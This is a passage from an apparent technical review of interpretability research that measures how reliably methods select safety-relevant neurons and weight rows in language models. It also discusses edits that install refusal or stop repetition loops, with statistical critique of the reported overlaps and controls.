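Retraining the probe with another seed gave an average Jaccard index of 0.77. The index was 0.91 and 0.88 for the two Llama models but only 0.63 to 0.74 for the Qwen2.5 and Phi models. Replacing one collection of harmful prompts with another gave an average index of 0.90.

Scoring variants can also differ in consistency. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) scores attention heads with two variants, one that makes a head attend evenly to all earlier tokens and one that shrinks its output. The top heads were more consistent across datasets with the first variant.

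### Comparing two sets or ten

Part of the disagreement arises because NeST's index for datasets compares two selections, while Li and colleagues compare ten at once. Adding a set can't enlarge the intersection or shrink the union, so the overlap of all ten sets can't be higher than the overlap of any two of them.

The size of the difference depends on which components change. Suppose every list has the same length and contains the same stable core, which makes up a fraction $c$ of it. If the rest of each list consists of components that appear in no other list, then

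$$J_2 = \frac{c}{2-c}, \qquad J_{10} = \frac{c}{c + 10(1-c)}.$$

If lists of equal length share 80% of their entries and the rest of each list is unique to it, the overlap index (shared entries divided by all distinct entries) is 0.67 for two lists but 0.29 for ten. The value for ten lists matches the index for SNIP's top 1% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Li and colleagues describe as low to moderate overlap.

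The opposite assumption is that the borderline components form a small pool, and each enters any given list half the time. Two lists then share some borderline components as well as the core, and the union soon stops growing because every component in the pool has already appeared. The table applies both assumptions to the two-way results of the more favourable studies. For Chen and colleagues, "95% overlap" is taken to mean that two lists of equal length share 95% of their neurons.

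| Result | Two-way index | Ten-way, replacements always new | Ten-way, small borderline pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeST, probe seeds, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| NeST, probe seeds, average | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| NeST, harmful datasets, average | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Chen and colleagues, training seeds | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

The true values probably lie between those in the two columns. For SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with utility neurons removed, adding the last of the nine sampled datasets reduced the overlap by 3.3%. The first assumption predicts that it would fall by about 8%, and the second by less than 1%.

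NeST's results for probe seeds are therefore no better than many of the overlaps that Li and colleagues found disappointing. For Qwen2.5-7B, the converted value is below most of the raw SNIP results, or level with the middle of them. A ten-way index is a good test of whether any components appear every time, but it gets lower as researchers test more datasets, so it is a poor basis for comparing studies. The average index over all pairs does not have this problem.

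Some disagreement remains after the conversion. NeST's probe contrasts harmful prompts with benign ones, so it should already exclude most neurons that respond to prompts of any kind. Its result across datasets is therefore more fairly compared with the overlaps after removing utility components. Those overlaps were at most 0.37, while NeST's result converts to at least 0.65.

### What changed between repetitions

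The studies also repeated different parts of the process. Li and colleagues changed the harmful prompts. Chen and colleagues changed the training seeds but kept the same base model and training data. NeST's seed test used the same model and prompts and changed only how the probe was trained.

The ten datasets in the convergence study combine two kinds of variation, because nine were samples from one collection and the tenth came from elsewhere. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, once utility neurons were removed, the neurons SafeNeuron selected with the tenth dataset overlapped less with those from each of the other nine. The overlap for each of these pairs was at least 0.10 below that of any other pair. Adding the tenth dataset last reduced the overlap across all the datasets by 23.7%, to 0.19, so the overlap among the other nine must have been about 0.25. Changing the source made the selection less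 stable, but it was unstable even among samples that were nearly identical in meaning.

The kind of harm also mattered. Li and colleagues built datasets that each covered a single category, such as drugs or cybercrime, and measured how similar the datasets were in meaning. SNIP and Wanda tended to select similar weights for similar datasets, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. For SafeNeuron the correlations were 0.12 to 0.28. The SNIP and Wanda figures come from five categories, or ten pairs, and each category appears in four of the pairs, so the figures are less certain than if they came from ten independent observations. If the correlation is real, it is a component-by-category interaction, which counts as error for an edit that should cover all harmful requests, but not for one like that of Kasliwal and colleagues, who selected components separately for each category.

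NeST's result across datasets looks steadier partly because the comparison kept the benign prompts and the probe settings the same. In nine of the ten models, changing the harmful dataset altered the selection less than changing the probe's seed did. If the dataset test had also used a new seed each time, the seed alone would have caused more disagreement. Both probes therefore probably started from the same random weights, which would explain part of the 0.90.

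The shared benign prompts may have a similar effect. They came from a collection of reasoning questions, which differ from harmful requests in style as well as harmfulness. A neuron that responds to short, direct requests could separate the two groups whichever harmful dataset the researchers used. Changing the harmful prompts, the benign prompts and the seed together would give a better estimate.

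With thousands of neurons as inputs, many combinations of probe weights can probably separate the prompts about equally well, and the seed influences which one training reaches. Behrouzi and colleagues suggest that the neurons that change between seeds are mainly redundant or close to the threshold. Averaging the weights of several probes trained with different seeds before selecting neurons should make the list of neurons more stable. This is one of the easier sources of error to reduce, because the activations are already on disk and a linear probe takes little compute to train.

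Unstable selection did not obviously harm the edit. Qwen2.5-7B had the least stable list of selected neurons, yet jailbreaks succeeded on only 0.6% of prompts after the edit. The worst result was 5.3%, on Gemma-7B, whose list was among the more stable. But each figure seems to come from a single selection. Behrouzi and colleagues also did not train randomly chosen neurons for comparison, so the edit might work nearly as well on a rather different set of neurons.

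Chen and colleagues' setup favoured finding the same neurons across runs. All five runs for a model started from the same pretrained network, and the training method, (IA)³, left the original weights unchanged and learned only a multiplier for each MLP activation. It trained about 0.005% as many parameters as full fine-tuning would. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that developers often fine-tune all of a model's weights, and that the effect on safety neurons is unknown.

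The change score also favors neurons that were already very active in the base model. If training changes a neuron's typical activation of 10 by 5%, the difference is 0.5, but a 50% change to a typical activation of 0.5 is a difference of only 0.25. Large activations would tend to put the same neurons at the top after every run. They can't fully explain the 95%, though, because the safety rankings correlated much less with rankings from training on reasoning or information extraction. Dividing each change by the neuron's usual activation would show how much of the 95% depends on activation size.

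Smaller selections do not always overlap less. NeST is the most selective of these methods. If it updated each selected neuron separately, it would train 5.7 million parameters on Qwen2.5-7B. At 3,584 weights per neuron, that is about 1,600 neurons, or 0.15% of the roughly one million that the probes covered. Within a single method, however, overlap did rise with the size of the selection. SNIP's overlap on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 0.29 for the top 1% to 0.42 for the top 9%. Chance does not explain this increase, because the overlap expected by chance among ten sets is negligible at either size.

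Two datasets can also select different weights in the same neurons. For example, one dataset might select 40 of a neuron's 4,096 weights, and another might select 40 different ones. An edit that freezes only the selected weights would then differ between the datasets, but an edit that retrains the whole neuron would not. SNIP and Wanda selections might therefore look more stable if researchers counted the selected weights in each neuron's row of the weight matrix and compared those counts across datasets.

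### Models trained separately

Runs that share a base model also let us match neurons, since each neuron has the same index in every run. Behrouzi and colleagues selected neurons in ten base models, then retrained the same neurons in versions that other developers had fine-tuned for purposes such as medicine or programming. The average jailbreak success rate fell from 53.8% to 0.8%. This shows that a selection can remain useful after further training, but without a control it doesn't show that the same neurons would still rank highest.

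Head numbers don't correspond between two models trained from different random weights. Swapping two heads in a layer, along with the weights that read their outputs, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so a given function is as likely to be learned by head 3 as by head 7. A Jaccard index based on head numbers could therefore be close to chance even if both models had learned the same mechanism.

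In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for similarities that don't depend on numbering. Trott examined 1-back heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine training seeds for each size. A head's score was the share of its attention that went to the preceding token, averaged over every token in a sentence except the first.

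These heads appeared at almost the same time in every model, after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. For models of the same size, the curves showing the highest score over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds. The heads' location was less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. The curves can still agree because they track the highest score at each step, regardless of which head has it.

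Trott measured only where the heads attend, so two heads with the same score could still affect the output differently. Refusal components could well vary more between seeds than 1-back heads do, because a 1-back head does a simple job that helps with nearly all text, while models mostly learn refusal in later training.

Comparing selections across models pretrained from different seeds requires matching their components by what they do before calculating overlap. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares heads by their attention score matrices. These matrices describe relations between tokens of the same text, so they have the same meaning in every model. Matching is necessary for a claim about a whole family of models, but not for editing one finished checkpoint. Even five runs with 95% overlap provide little support for such a claim if they all began from the same pretrained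 weights.

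## Installing refusal by zeroing weight rows

Comparing selections across datasets and seeds measures how much they change, but testing whether the selected components matter requires editing them. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar and colleagues zeroed the weight rows that each selector chose, without retraining, and measured how the model behaved afterwards.

Zeroing is a stricter test of a selector than fine-tuning, because training can make up for a poor choice of components. When Kasliwal and colleagues retrained the lowest-ranked channels, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusal of hate prompts still rose from 61.8% to 74.6%, compared with 83.6% for the highest-ranked channels.

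### Deleting from both ends of a ranking

Eswar and colleagues began with general language ability. They ranked rows by their importance for predicting the next token of ordinary text, zeroed some of them, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right).$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The unedited Llama-3.1-8B has a perplexity of 10.6.

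Least-relevant-first deletion zeroes the lowest-ranked rows. If the selector is valid, the model can do without these rows, so perplexity should barely rise. Most-relevant-first deletion zeroes the highest-ranked rows, and perplexity should rise sharply. The validity gap is the perplexity after most-relevant-first deletion minus the perplexity after least-relevant-first deletion.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with 30% of rows deleted. The stability columns compare scores computed from 8 and from 128 text samples. "Combined" averages each row's ranks under LRP and IG.

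| Selector | Spearman | Jaccard, 30% of rows | Perplexity without "dispensable" rows | Perplexity without "important" rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 0.98 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 0.93 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| IG | 0.965 | 0.76 | 98 | 1.40 million |
| Combined | 0.945 | 0.73 | 66 | 1.54 million |
| LRP | 0.913 | 0.63 | 830 | 8.32 million |

The two most stable selectors were by far the worst at finding rows the model could do without. Zeroing the rows that mean activation ranked lowest left Llama-3.1-8B no better at predicting text than a model that gives every token in the vocabulary equal probability. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, so such a model would have a perplexity of about 128,000.

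The validity gap is a poor summary of these results because it subtracts perplexities. Weight magnitude has a gap of 976,135, larger than mean activation's 790,875, although deleting its "dispensable" rows raised perplexity above a million. LRP's gap is six times IG's, although deleting LRP's dispensable rows did more damage. Once a model is ruined, it hardly matters whether its perplexity is one million or eight million, but that difference dominates the gap. Dividing the perplexities instead gives ratios of about 14,000 for IG, 10,000 for LRP, 7 for mean activation and 2 for weight magnitude.

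Deleting 30% of rows badly damaged the model, even with the better selection methods. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell from 67% to 38% with IG, 32% with random deletion, 30% with mean activation and 29% with LRP. LRP's advantage in perplexity therefore had no practical value at that level of deletion. With 10% of rows deleted, accuracy was 58% for IG, 33% for LRP and 28% for mean activation.

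Mean activation is also more useful than the table suggests. Deleting the 5% of rows it ranked highest raised perplexity to 715,000, about as much as deleting the top 5% under IG (653,000) or LRP (611,000). Two random deletions of the same size gave 101 and 5,647. So rows with large activations usually matter, but rows with small ones may too. On Gemma-3-12B, deleting the bottom 10% under mean activation did not change perplexity, while deleting the bottom 10% under IG raised it from 19 to 57. Deleting the bottom 20% under mean activation destroyed that model as well. The validity of mean activation therefore depends on the model and on where in the ranking the cut falls.

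### How a stable score goes wrong

A consistent bias can make a score almost perfectly reliable. Suppose the score of row $i$ is

$$x_i = u_i + b_i + e_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the real effect of deleting the row, $b_i$ is a bias that is the same in every batch of text, and $e_i$ is an error that changes from batch to batch. If the three are unrelated, then

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_u+\sigma^2_b}{\sigma^2_u+\sigma^2_b+\sigma^2_e}, \qquad \text{correlation with the real effect} = \frac{\sigma_u}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_u+\sigma^2_b+\sigma^2_e}}.$$

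The bias raises the score's reliability and lowers its validity. If the real effect, the bias $b_i$ and the noise $e_i$ have variances of 1, 98 and 1, the score has a reliability of 0.99 but a correlation of 0.1 with the real effect. With variances of 9, 0 and 1, the reliability falls to 0.9 and the correlation rises to 0.95. Averaging over more text shrinks $e_i$ but does not change $b_i$.

Mean activation is biased toward rows whose outputs are typically large. A row that produces large numbers does so on nearly any text, so eight samples are enough to rank it. Wanda's ranking is even steadier because its score also uses the weights, which don't change between samples. But mean activation ignores how strongly later layers respond to a row, which also affects what happens when the row is removed. The bias can even reverse the order of the rows. Over all the rows of Llama-3.1-8B, mean activation's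 ranking had a correlation of −0.44 with IG's and −0.36 with LRP's.

The stability figures need some interpretation too, because the 8 samples are a subset of the 128. If $x$ is the error variance of one sample divided by the universe-score variance, the expected correlation between the two nested averages is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1+x/128}{1+x/8}}.$$

If we treat the Spearman correlation as a Pearson correlation, LRP's 0.913 gives $x \approx 1.7$. Two separate batches of 8 would then correlate at about 0.82, and two separate batches of 128 at about 0.99. The nesting makes the small batches look more reliable than they are, but Eswar and colleagues used scores from 128 samples for deletion, and those are probably more reliable than one would infer from 0.913.

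That estimate covers only new samples from the same source. Eswar and colleagues also swapped the Wikipedia text for web text from C4, which changed IG's list of bottom-ranked rows less than LRP's but changed its perplexity after deletion more. The swap replaced 13% of IG's rows, and perplexity doubled from 98 to 206. It replaced about 21% of LRP's rows, and perplexity improved slightly, from 830 to 732.

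### Scoring rows for refusal

To install refusal, Eswar and colleagues looked for rows that help the model comply with harmful requests and set them to zero. They used the same prompts as Kasliwal and colleagues, which come from *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024). Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite ordinary instructions so that each involved one of five topics: hate speech, crime planning, sexual content, health consultation or legal opinion. Eswar and colleagues computed their scores from 64 pairs, each containing a rewritten prompt and its original.

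They measured how strongly the model leaned towards refusal with a margin $m(x)$, computed from the model's logits (raw scores) for the first token of its answer. The pseudocode subtracts the average logit of compliant openings, such as "Sure", from the average for refusing ones, such as "Unfortunately". The main text instead uses the highest logit in each group, which could produce a different ranking.

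LRP or IG then gives each row a signed relevance $R_i(x)$ for the margin. Negative relevance means that the row favours compliance, so the method keeps only that part and averages it over a set of prompts $D$:

$$I_i(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\max(-R_i(x), 0).$$

It converts these averages to percentile ranks within each layer, written $r(\cdot)$, and combines them:

$$S_i = r(I_i^{\text{harmful}}) - r(I_i^{\text{benign}}) - \lambda\, r(I_i^{\text{LM}}).$$

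The last term penalizes rows that the model needs for ordinary text, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The edit zeroes the fraction $k$ of rows with the highest $S_i$. Here is an invented example with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Row | Harmful | Benign | Ordinary text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.50 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.95 − 0.25 − 0.45 = 0.25 |
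| C | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.99 − 0.97 − 0.05 = −0.03 |

Row C promotes compliance the most, but also does so on harmless prompts. Row B has the largest contrast between harmful and benign prompts, but the penalty moves it below row A. The penalty seems to work in practice. In one series of hate edits that zeroed 2% of rows, selected by LRP, raising $\lambda$ from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered perplexity from 21 to 13 and increased refusal from 70% to 81%.

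Subtracting two similar rankings can make the result much less reliable than either. If both have reliability $R$ and equal variance, their errors are unrelated, and they correlate at $r$, the reliability of the difference is

$$R_D = \frac{R-r}{1-r}.$$

With $R = 0.98$ and $r = 0.95$, this is only 0.6, because the subtraction removes most of what the rankings have in common and keeps the errors of both. Pairing similar prompts may help, since some errors would then cancel. The stability figures for LRP and IG are for the language-modelling scores, so they don't measure how much the refusal scores vary when the 64 pairs change.

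### What the edits did

The table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusal rates on 500 test prompts per topic. Before editing, the model refused 48.8% of hate prompts and 2.4% of legal ones. The layer-matched controls zero as many rows in each layer as the LRP edit does, but the rows are random. Their figures are averages over three random selections of rows.

| Topic | LRP | IG | Combined | Mean activation | Layer-matched controls |
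|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 82% | 84% | 85% | 12% | 27% |
| Crime | 91% | 84% | 95% | 8% | 26% |
| Sexual content | 49% | 54% | 53% | 1% | 4% |
| Medical | 74% | 58% | 80% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 48% | 54% | 38% | 4% | 0.5% |

On hate and crime, zeroing the rows selected by the attribution methods raised refusal to between 82% and 95%. The edited models refused at most 8% of the original harmless instructions, and their perplexity rose by only 2 to 4 points. Zeroing the rows selected by mean activation made the model refuse less than before. This is partly because mean activation does not distinguish rows that favour compliance from rows that favour refusal, so bias alone does not explain the failure.

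LRP beat the layer-matched controls on all five topics, by 46 to 77 points when Eswar and colleagues evaluated both in the same run, so choosing the right layers is clearly not enough. But LRP's score also penalises rows that ordinary text depends on, which the random choice does not. Zeroing a random 2% of rows raised perplexity to 32, while zeroing LRP's 2% for hate left it at 13. On medical and legal prompts the controls had 10% of their rows zeroed, and a model that produces garbled text will not produce recognisable refusals. Controls matched on importance for ordinary text as well as on layer would isolate the refusal signal better. On hate, the controls refused less than the unedited model, so the LRP edit led them by 54 points but gained about 33 points over the unedited model.

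The harmless test prompts were easy because they were the ordinary instructions from before the rewriting. OR-Bench-Hard is a harder test of over-refusal, with 1,000 prompts that sound dangerous but are meant to be safe. The attribution edits raised refusal there from about 30% to between 57% and 88%. With the LRP edit for crime, the model refused 91% of crime prompts and 88% of OR-Bench-Hard, so it hardly distinguished harmful requests from ones that only sound harmful. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built this subset from prompts that at least three large models had rejected, and they warn that it exaggerates over-refusal and may include debatable prompts. The increase is still large, and random deletions raised the rate only to between 35% and 46%.

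The edits also damaged mathematical ability, which could not be seen from perplexity. Accuracy on GSM8K was 51% before editing, and the hate and crime edits lowered it by 22 to 34 points. Zeroing itself seems to be the main cause, since zeroing a random 0.5% to 1% of rows lowered accuracy by 43 to 50 points. When Kasliwal and colleagues retrained the selected weights of the same model, GSM8K accuracy stayed between 83% and 84%. However, they included four worked examples in the prompt and Eswar and colleagues included none, so part of the loss Eswar and colleagues measured may come from answers in the wrong format.

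For medical and legal prompts, the LRP edits removed 10% of all rows and badly damaged the model. Perplexity reached 40 and 50, GSM8K accuracy fell to zero, and MMLU accuracy fell from 68% to 23%, about chance level. Eswar and colleagues attribute this to the topics rather than the selector, because these topics have fewer rows with a strong contrast. Under LRP, the share is 1.9% for legal prompts, compared with 5.8% for hate. Yet IG reached 54% refusal on legal prompts by zeroing only 1% of rows, at a perplexity of 13. That edit also reduced GSM8K accuracy to 6%, but the need to remove a tenth of the rows clearly came from LRP as well as from the topic.

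The prompts may explain the weak contrast. Lee and colleagues' legal prompts include a request for three aspects of copyright law, and their health prompts include a request for advice on treating a cold. Most people would want a model to answer both. An edit that makes the model refuse them has to separate one harmless topic from others, with little help from what the model has learned about harm.

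### Chosen settings and a shared vocabulary

Eswar and colleagues tried 36 combinations of $\lambda$ and $k$ for each attribution edit and reported the one that refused the most test prompts while keeping refusal of harmless prompts within 10% and perplexity within 100. No combination met the first limit for IG on sexual content, so they relaxed it, and that edit refused 18% of harmless prompts. Choosing the combination by its refusal rate on the test prompts inflates the reported rate. At 85% refusal on 500 prompts, the standard error is 1.6 points, and the best of 36 equally good, independent settings would score about 3 points too high. The true inflation from sampling should be smaller, because every setting was tested on the same prompts. The perplexity limit probably did more harm, because it let the search accept badly damaged models in exchange for more refusals.

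Each combination of model, selector and topic also had only one run. When Eswar and colleagues rescored the LRP edits for the comparison with the controls, the rates changed by 1 to 8 points, with legal refusal rising from 48% to 56%. Noise of that size can't explain the lead over the controls, but it makes many comparisons between LRP and IG meaningless. Eswar and colleagues report that the better method depends on the model. The evidence for this is convincing on the two smaller Llama models, where IG won nine of ten comparisons, some by nearly 40 points. On the two 8-billion-parameter models, each method won five comparisons, and several margins were within the noise.

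The method of counting refusals is a more serious weakness. The score picks out rows that affect the first word of a refusal, and the judge is a small classifier that responds to refusal phrases. A model that apologized and then helped could satisfy both. Eswar and colleagues reply that the edits also raised refusal on SORRY-Bench, which covers 45 kinds of harm. This shows that the effect transfers to new prompts, but the same classifier judged those answers, so the edits may have changed only the wording. The choice of judge matters even for the unedited model. Kasliwal and colleagues, who added a language model as a second judge, counted 61.8% refusal on hate prompts, while Eswar and colleagues counted 48.8%.

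### Different rows, same refusal

For the same model and topic, the top 1% of rows under LRP and under IG barely overlapped (Jaccard index 0.03 to 0.06), yet both methods produced working refusal edits on hate and crime. The estimator affected which rows were selected far more than the kind of harm did. On Qwen3-8B, the Jaccard index was 0.445 between LRP's rows for hate and for crime, but 0.049 between LRP's and IG's rows for hate.

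Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal lies in a "redundant subspace", where many different sets of rows are sufficient. The overlap is a little larger than the 3 to 6 rows in every 100 that they describe. Two lists of equal length with an index of 0.059, the figure for hate on Llama-3.1-8B, share 11% of their rows, or about 1,500 out of 13,763. Chance would give about 140. The shared rows might produce much of the effect of both edits. For hate, the actual edits zeroed 2% of rows with LRP and 0.5% with IG, so the overlap at 1% does not describe them exactly.

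"Redundant" can also suggest the wrong mechanism. These edits delete rows that favour compliance, and if the model had spare copies of what those rows do, deleting one copy would change little. Two mostly separate deletions with the same effect look more like interruptions of one process at different stages. The layers fit this picture, since 44% of LRP's top rows for hate on Llama-3.1-8B were in the last third of the network and 40% of IG's were in the first third. The alternative is that many moderate disturbances push the model towards refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found something similar with activations. They computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The directions differed, but steering with them produced a shared trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

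The experiments show that zeroing certain rows is enough to install refusal, but they do not test whether any particular row is needed. Zeroing only the rows that both LRP and IG select would show whether those rows are enough on their own. Repeating each edit with those rows left intact would show whether the edit can work without them.

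## Repairing repetition loops: unstable rankings, useful edits

Lazaridis and colleagues edited a few neurons to stop models from repeating themselves endlessly. They measured both how much the ranking of neurons changed and how well the edits worked on the same models, so their results are relevant here even though repetition is a behavioural fault and fixing it is not a safety edit in the narrow sense.

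The models, Google's Gemma 4 family, sometimes get stuck in a loop when asked for a long factual list, such as the 88 constellations or every episode of *The Wire*. In a tight loop, the model repeats the same few tokens exactly. In a soft loop, the list continues but its entries all become the same answer. On the worst prompts, seven of eight answers looped.

### From one loop to a tested edit

The procedure starts from one looping output, called a capture. Lazaridis and colleagues zeroed the attention block or MLP of one layer at a time and measured how far the probability of the looping word fell. They then scored MLP neurons by gradient times activation. To build candidate edits, they zeroed the output weights of the top-ranked neurons, scaled them up or down, or reversed their sign. They tested each candidate on 128 complete answers, using eight prompts with eight sampling seeds each,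 with the model's thinking mode on and off.

The 26B model needed a different score because its router sends each token to 8 of 128 small MLPs (experts) in every layer. Lazaridis and colleagues looked for experts that the router chose much more often inside a loop than before it. Three such experts each received under 6% of tokens before the loop and over 60% inside it.

| Model | Selected edit | Loops in 128 answers, before and after |
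|---|---|---|
| E2B | reverse one neuron in layer 10, amplify one in layer 12 | 13 → 0 |
| E4B | zero 3 neurons in layer 18 | 14 → 2 |
| 31B | zero 1,062 neurons in layer 36 | 14 → 1 |
| 26B | switch off 3 experts | 10 → 3 |

In E2B, the layer test picked out the wrong layers to edit. The looping token, the start of "Scorpius", had a probability of 0.99997, and zeroing the MLP of layer 13 or 15 or the attention of layer 14 nearly eliminated it. But zeroing loop-promoting neurons in layer 15 was worse than doing nothing, because the model settled on another constellation. Lazaridis and colleagues found layer 10 only by trying edits in every layer from 8 to 20. Earlier work on editing facts also found that the best place to edit can differ from the one a localization test picks out.

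### How much the ranking changed

To test stability, Lazaridis and colleagues compared six captures per model. In E4B, the neuron rankings had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.056, and the top 100 neurons had a mean overlap of 0.097. In 31B, the figures were 0.122 and 0.205. The layer with the strongest effect never matched the layer they had edited.

The overlaps are low, but well above chance. For lists of 100 neurons, an overlap of 0.097 means about 10 shared neurons if it is a fraction of the list, or about 18 if it is a Jaccard index. Two random lists of that size from the same E4B layer, which has about 10,000 MLP neurons, would share about one neuron on average.

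Spearman correlation makes the top of the ranking look less stable than it is. If two captures ranked the same 100 of 10,240 neurons highest but ordered everything else at random, their Spearman correlation would be only about 0.03. A correlation of 0.056 is therefore compatible with almost any degree of agreement at the top.

### How many captures would be enough

The Spearman–Brown formula implies that one would have to average $4(1-r)/r$ captures to reach a reliability of 0.80, where $r$ is the reliability of a single capture. For E4B, $r = 0.056$, which gives $4 \times 0.944 / 0.056 = 67.4$, or 68 captures. The table also includes two small models from other developers, on which Lazaridis and colleagues ran exploratory tests.

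| Model | Mean Spearman correlation | Reliability of six captures averaged | Captures needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 0.45 | 29 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.056 | 0.26 | 68 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.024 | 0.13 | 163 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking | 0.004 | 0.02 | about 1,000 |

These numbers apply to averaged ranks. Averaging the raw scores could give a different result, since a capture with unusually large gradients would dominate the average. The numbers are also imprecise, because six captures form only 15 pairs and each capture appears in five of them. E4B would need 130 captures if its true mean correlation were 0.03, but 36 if it were 0.10.

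The most doubtful assumption is that captures are interchangeable, meaning that they are random draws from all the loops the edit should stop and that any two should agree equally well on average. In 31B, the prompt about the series *Firefly* often collapses onto the title "The Message", while the one about *The Wire* collapses onto "The Detail". Different neurons partly support these two loops, so two captures from the same prompt probably agree more than two from different prompts.

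Suppose that captures from the same prompt correlate at 0.30 and captures from different prompts at 0.056. With 68 different prompts, the reliability is 0.80 as before. With 34 captures from each of two prompts, it is

$$\frac{0.056}{0.056 + \dfrac{0.244}{2} + \dfrac{0.70}{68}} = 0.30,$$

and further captures from those prompts could raise it only to 0.31. This is a realistic worry for E4B, where all 14 loops in the unedited model's 128 answers came from two prompts. Anyone who wanted 68 useful captures would have to find many more prompts that make the model loop.

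Different loops may have different mechanisms. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compares repetition that follows ordinary text with repetition induced by examples in the prompt, and concludes that several mechanisms can produce the same output. Attention heads also contribute differently to the first repetitions than to later cycles, so the ranking could depend on when a researcher captures the loop. Averaging over many captures would then favour neurons that matter a little in every kind of loop over those that drive one kind.

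Averaging on this scale is feasible when loops are easy to collect. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) identifies neurons by comparing activations before and after repetition begins, and shows activations averaged over 1,000 texts. Even if single texts were as unreliable as E4B's captures, that average would have a reliability of 0.98, assuming the texts were interchangeable.

### What the edits did on new prompts

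Lazaridis and colleagues then tested the four edits, unchanged, on six new prompts with eight new seeds. Loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 answers, a reduction of 74%. On the prompts used to choose the edits, the reduction was 88% (from 51 to 6 in 512). Edits picked as the best of many candidates normally do somewhat worse on new prompts, and the drop here is modest. Most of the improvement came from E4B and 31B. Answers to the same prompt tend to fail together, so 384 answers to six prompts provide less evidence than 384 independent answers would.

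The single-neuron edit in the paper's title did much worse. Reversing one neuron in E2B removed all 13 loops on the original prompts. On the new prompts, it removed five of the six loops but created three others, leaving four in 96 answers. The number of answers that ended naturally fell from 90 to 81.

Loop counts can also hide a change in the kind of failure. General benchmarks showed no statistically detectable losses after the edit, but total failures rose from 32 to 38 in 48 answers when 31B had 4,000 or 8,000 tokens for its three worst prompts. Tight loops fell from 24 to 10, while answers in which the model kept correcting itself until it ran out of tokens rose from 6 to 26. Lazaridis and colleagues attribute this to missing knowledge. If a model can't recall an episode title, stopping the loop doesn't help it do so.

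### Score or search

Lazaridis and colleagues needed the search for several choices that the ranking could not settle. In E2B, it showed which layer to edit and that reversing a neuron worked better than zeroing it. After they zeroed the top three neurons of layer 10, the model still looped in 4 of 128 answers, each time on a different constellation. But the score did narrow the choice within the layer, since the reversed neuron was the one ranked as the strongest promoter of the loop.

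In 31B, the search also determined how to combine captures. With thinking on, the unedited model looped in 13 of 64 answers. These are the best results for five ways of choosing neurons from the *Firefly* and *Wire* captures:

- neurons near the top of both lists (10 to 33 neurons): 9 loops
- neurons in the top 200 of either list (367): 6 loops
- the top 1,000 for *The Wire* alone: 4 loops
- the top 1,000 by summed score: 1 loop
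- the top 1,000 for *Firefly* plus the top 100 for *The Wire*: no loops

Lazaridis and colleagues conclude that neurons common to both captures are the wrong target because each loop depends on its own drivers. Their comparison does not establish this, since zeroing the common neurons was also by far the smallest edit. Zeroing the top 33 from one capture would be a fairer comparison. Summing the scores ranks neurons by their average over the two captures, which is the remedy the D-study suggests. Summing worked practically as well as the combination they selected.

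Comparing the selected edits with random edits of the same size measures how much the score contributes. The selected edits did clearly better in some models and modes, but not in others. In LFM2.5, the selected edit reduced the number of loops from four to one, while five random edits left between one and four. With only five random edits, a selected edit that was no better than random would still beat all of them one time in six.

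Even a clear win over random edits would not show that the score alone was responsible, because the selected edit is the best of many candidates, while the random edits went through no search. A fair control would put random neurons through the same search, with the same layers, sizes and operations, and compare the best edit from each search on new prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of the candidates chosen by score work, against 5% of random ones. After 20 tests, the search would almost certainly have found a working edit with the score, and would have had a 64% chance of finding one without it. After four tests, the chances would be 87% and 19%. With a long enough search, the score affects how many tests it takes to find a working edit more than whether the search finds one.

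Testing each of E4B's 430,080 MLP neurons alone on 128 answers would require 55 million answers in total, before trying any combinations. A ranking that puts a few useful neurons in its first hundred can avoid most of that work, even if 90 of those hundred change with every capture.

The Qwen3.5 experiment gives the best example of a poor ranking leading to a useful edit. Its rankings correlated at 0.024, but reversing 100 neurons in layer 12 reduced loops from 74 to 42 on 400 prompts not used to choose the edit. The edit removed 56 loops and introduced 24, a difference that would rarely arise by chance ($p = 0.00045$). This result doesn't establish whether 100 random neurons could do the same after an equally long search.

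### Candidates for later testing

Using attribution to draw up a shortlist is an older idea. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, proposed checking components by exact patching, starting with the largest gradient estimates, to remove false positives. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, tested this with about 256 exact checks per layer, or 1% of the neurons in the largest model. On single prompts, checking the largest estimates found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

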